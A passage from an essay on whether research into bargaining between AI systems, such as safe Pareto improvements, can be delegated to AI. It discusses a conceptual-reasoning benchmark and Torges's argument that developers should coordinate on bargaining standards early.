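There is better data on the broader skill of reasoning about questions that no experiment or proof can settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests. The most heavily weighted one compares models' ratings of 1,461 arguments, on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, with experts' ratings. Another checks whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve near copies of oneself or accurate predictions of one's own behaviour. The index runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100, but disagreement among the experts limits scores to about 91 in practice.

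In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. These questions are close to the theory of bargaining between similar AI systems, and models probably do well on them because each one has a definite answer. Models do worse at judging how good an argument is. Scores on that test have risen steadily since late 2024, and from this Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling around August 2027. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so the test partly measures agreement with that person's judgment. However, other experts' ratings were much closer to the researcher's than the models' were.

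If the trend continues, waiting a year or two for better research assistants would not be a long delay. The case for delegating is strongest for mathematical questions. Cooper and colleagues explain that training depends heavily on reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify by experiment or proof.

Several open questions about safe Pareto improvements are of this formal kind, such as whether the guarantee still holds if one side can commit before the other, and whether a conditional offer can fix the program that rivals could exploit. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not depend on simultaneous commitments, but the details need checking. It would make sense to give such questions to AI now.

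A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it cannot show that real rivals will refrain from punishing a willingness to renegotiate, or that foreknowledge independence is the right condition to impose. A model could correctly prove the wrong theorem, and the people who asked for the proof might not notice. DiGiovanni names two main bottlenecks that could slow the delegation of this research to AI: working out which tasks people can trust AI to do when nobody can quickly check the answer, and a lack of data and infrastructure specific to the subject.

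For some questions, more reasoning may not lead systems to the same answer. He cites work by Cooper and others for the claim that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so later systems may inherit whatever attitudes earlier systems or their developers had. The benchmark's creators wrote 130 additional questions to measure these attitudes but left them out of the index, which measures ability.

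### Why Torges would not leave it to the systems

Optimists reply that a superintelligence would not need people to tell it the best theory of bargaining, which is very plausible. A few people have worked on safe Pareto improvements for about ten years, and a much more capable researcher would probably soon overtake them. But two systems may both understand the theory perfectly and still have to choose between its recommendations.

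Stefan Torges made this argument in a 2021 Center on Long-Term Risk article on coordination between developers. He imagined a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev in the Cuban Missile Crisis and argued that their intelligence would not guarantee a settlement. They might use different standards for an acceptable deal, or start with different beliefs about which threats were bluffs, and no rule of rationality determines which standard or starting beliefs are correct.

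The systems could negotiate over which standard to use, but each standard would favour one of them, so this would be another bargaining problem. Negotiating over how to choose a standard would create a third, and so on. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". A developer may also have fixed a system's standards before the system can reconsider them, either by accident or in an attempt to commit first.

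The regress means that agreement is not guaranteed, but it doesn't make agreement unlikely. People face the same regress whenever they negotiate, and they often stop it by following a custom, tossing a coin or losing patience. Torges accepts that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to look together for rules that both can accept, but he doubts whether training will select for this. A language model that learned to bargain by imitating people might use a human standard of fairness without reflecting on it, even though it could explain several alternatives if asked.

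Torges cites studies of the ultimatum game as evidence that upbringing matters. In this game, one person proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Western students offered 42% to 48% on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Some other studies found less cooperation between people from different cultures, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it. Today's large models learn from much of the same text, so their standards may differ less than those of two isolated societies. That would make the problem he describes less severe, though not for models that developers train separately to negotiate.

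### Ignorant developers

Torges thinks developers are in a better position to solve the problem than their systems will be, because developers know less. Suppose two developers must choose between two standards for their systems. One standard is worth 3 to the side with more military power and 1 to the other, and the other standard reverses this. If the systems end up with different standards, both sides get 0. Once the systems are running, each side knows which standard favours it and has a reason to hold out for it. But if, before then, each developer thinks it is equally likely to end up on either side, each standard is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to it on average. Both developers then care only about choosing the same standard, which they should be able to do by talking.

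He adds that people dislike losses and are not very sensitive to the size of very large gains, so they may care more about avoiding disaster than about winning a larger share. They also rarely know what the best possible deals look like, which gives them a reason to explore instead of committing to the deal that suits them best. Ignorance also makes them more likely to choose the wrong standard, which would do serious harm, but he considers a breakdown far worse.

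The argument weakens as developers learn more. A company or government that is clearly ahead can guess that it will have more power later, so it will prefer a standard that rewards power. If it puts the chance of this at 80%, that standard is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 to it, and the other is worth 1.4. The bargaining problem then returns in a milder form. So developers would do best to coordinate early, while they are still unsure who will be ahead.

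The developers could make their systems compatible, for instance by agreeing on features of training, or build a single system together. Torges does not assume that they would succeed. If one developer publicly chooses a standard first, the other does best to adopt it. If they are racing and choose at the same time, they may choose different standards. If they release new systems every few months, each may accept some failures, hoping that the other will adopt its standard. Coordination seems close to certain only when one developer is far ahead, and that developer may be powerful enough not to need an agreement.

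AI systems could also become compatible without anyone planning it. Developers might fix their systems after early versions deal badly with one another, or they might all adopt the same bargaining software because it works best. Trial and error is a reasonable plan for assistants that schedule meetings or sell bicycles, but a bad one where the first serious failure could be a war.

Developers who negotiate now can use AI without handing the decision to it. A model could search for training rules that suit both companies. It could also receive each company's confidential limits in a sealed system, like the one Dafoe proposed, and report only whether a deal is possible. Zhu and colleagues' chip traders gained from this kind of help because the model found exchanges they had missed. The developers would not have to trust the model's theory of fairness, since they could reject its proposals.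 AI would help less with disputes over who gets the larger share, and the companies might need permission from competition authorities to talk at all.

### How long the question can wait

Condition 6 requires someone to put the question to the delegates before anyone takes an irreversible step. Those who advise waiting treat this as easy because they assume people will still have all their options when capable systems arrive. That is a fair assumption for the mathematics, since a theorem will be just as true if AI proves it in 2028. It is less safe for the rules that companies and governments are already writing for their systems, because later systems may have to work within them.

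Developers could keep many options open with little effort. They could avoid binding their systems to demands that cannot be revised, allow for surrogate goals in their rules about changes to a system's values, and include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in training data, as DiGiovanni suggests. None of these steps requires a finished theory. He is cautious about going further because measures meant to prevent lock-out could have large side effects.

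Keeping every option open may be a mistake, though. If safe Pareto improvements turn out to be harder to arrange once the other side has committed, a developer that waits could lose the chance to arrange them. DiGiovanni lists this among the questions he has not settled. A developer that wants AI to answer it will have to ask before its own systems begin making commitments, when the available models may still be poor at this kind of reasoning.
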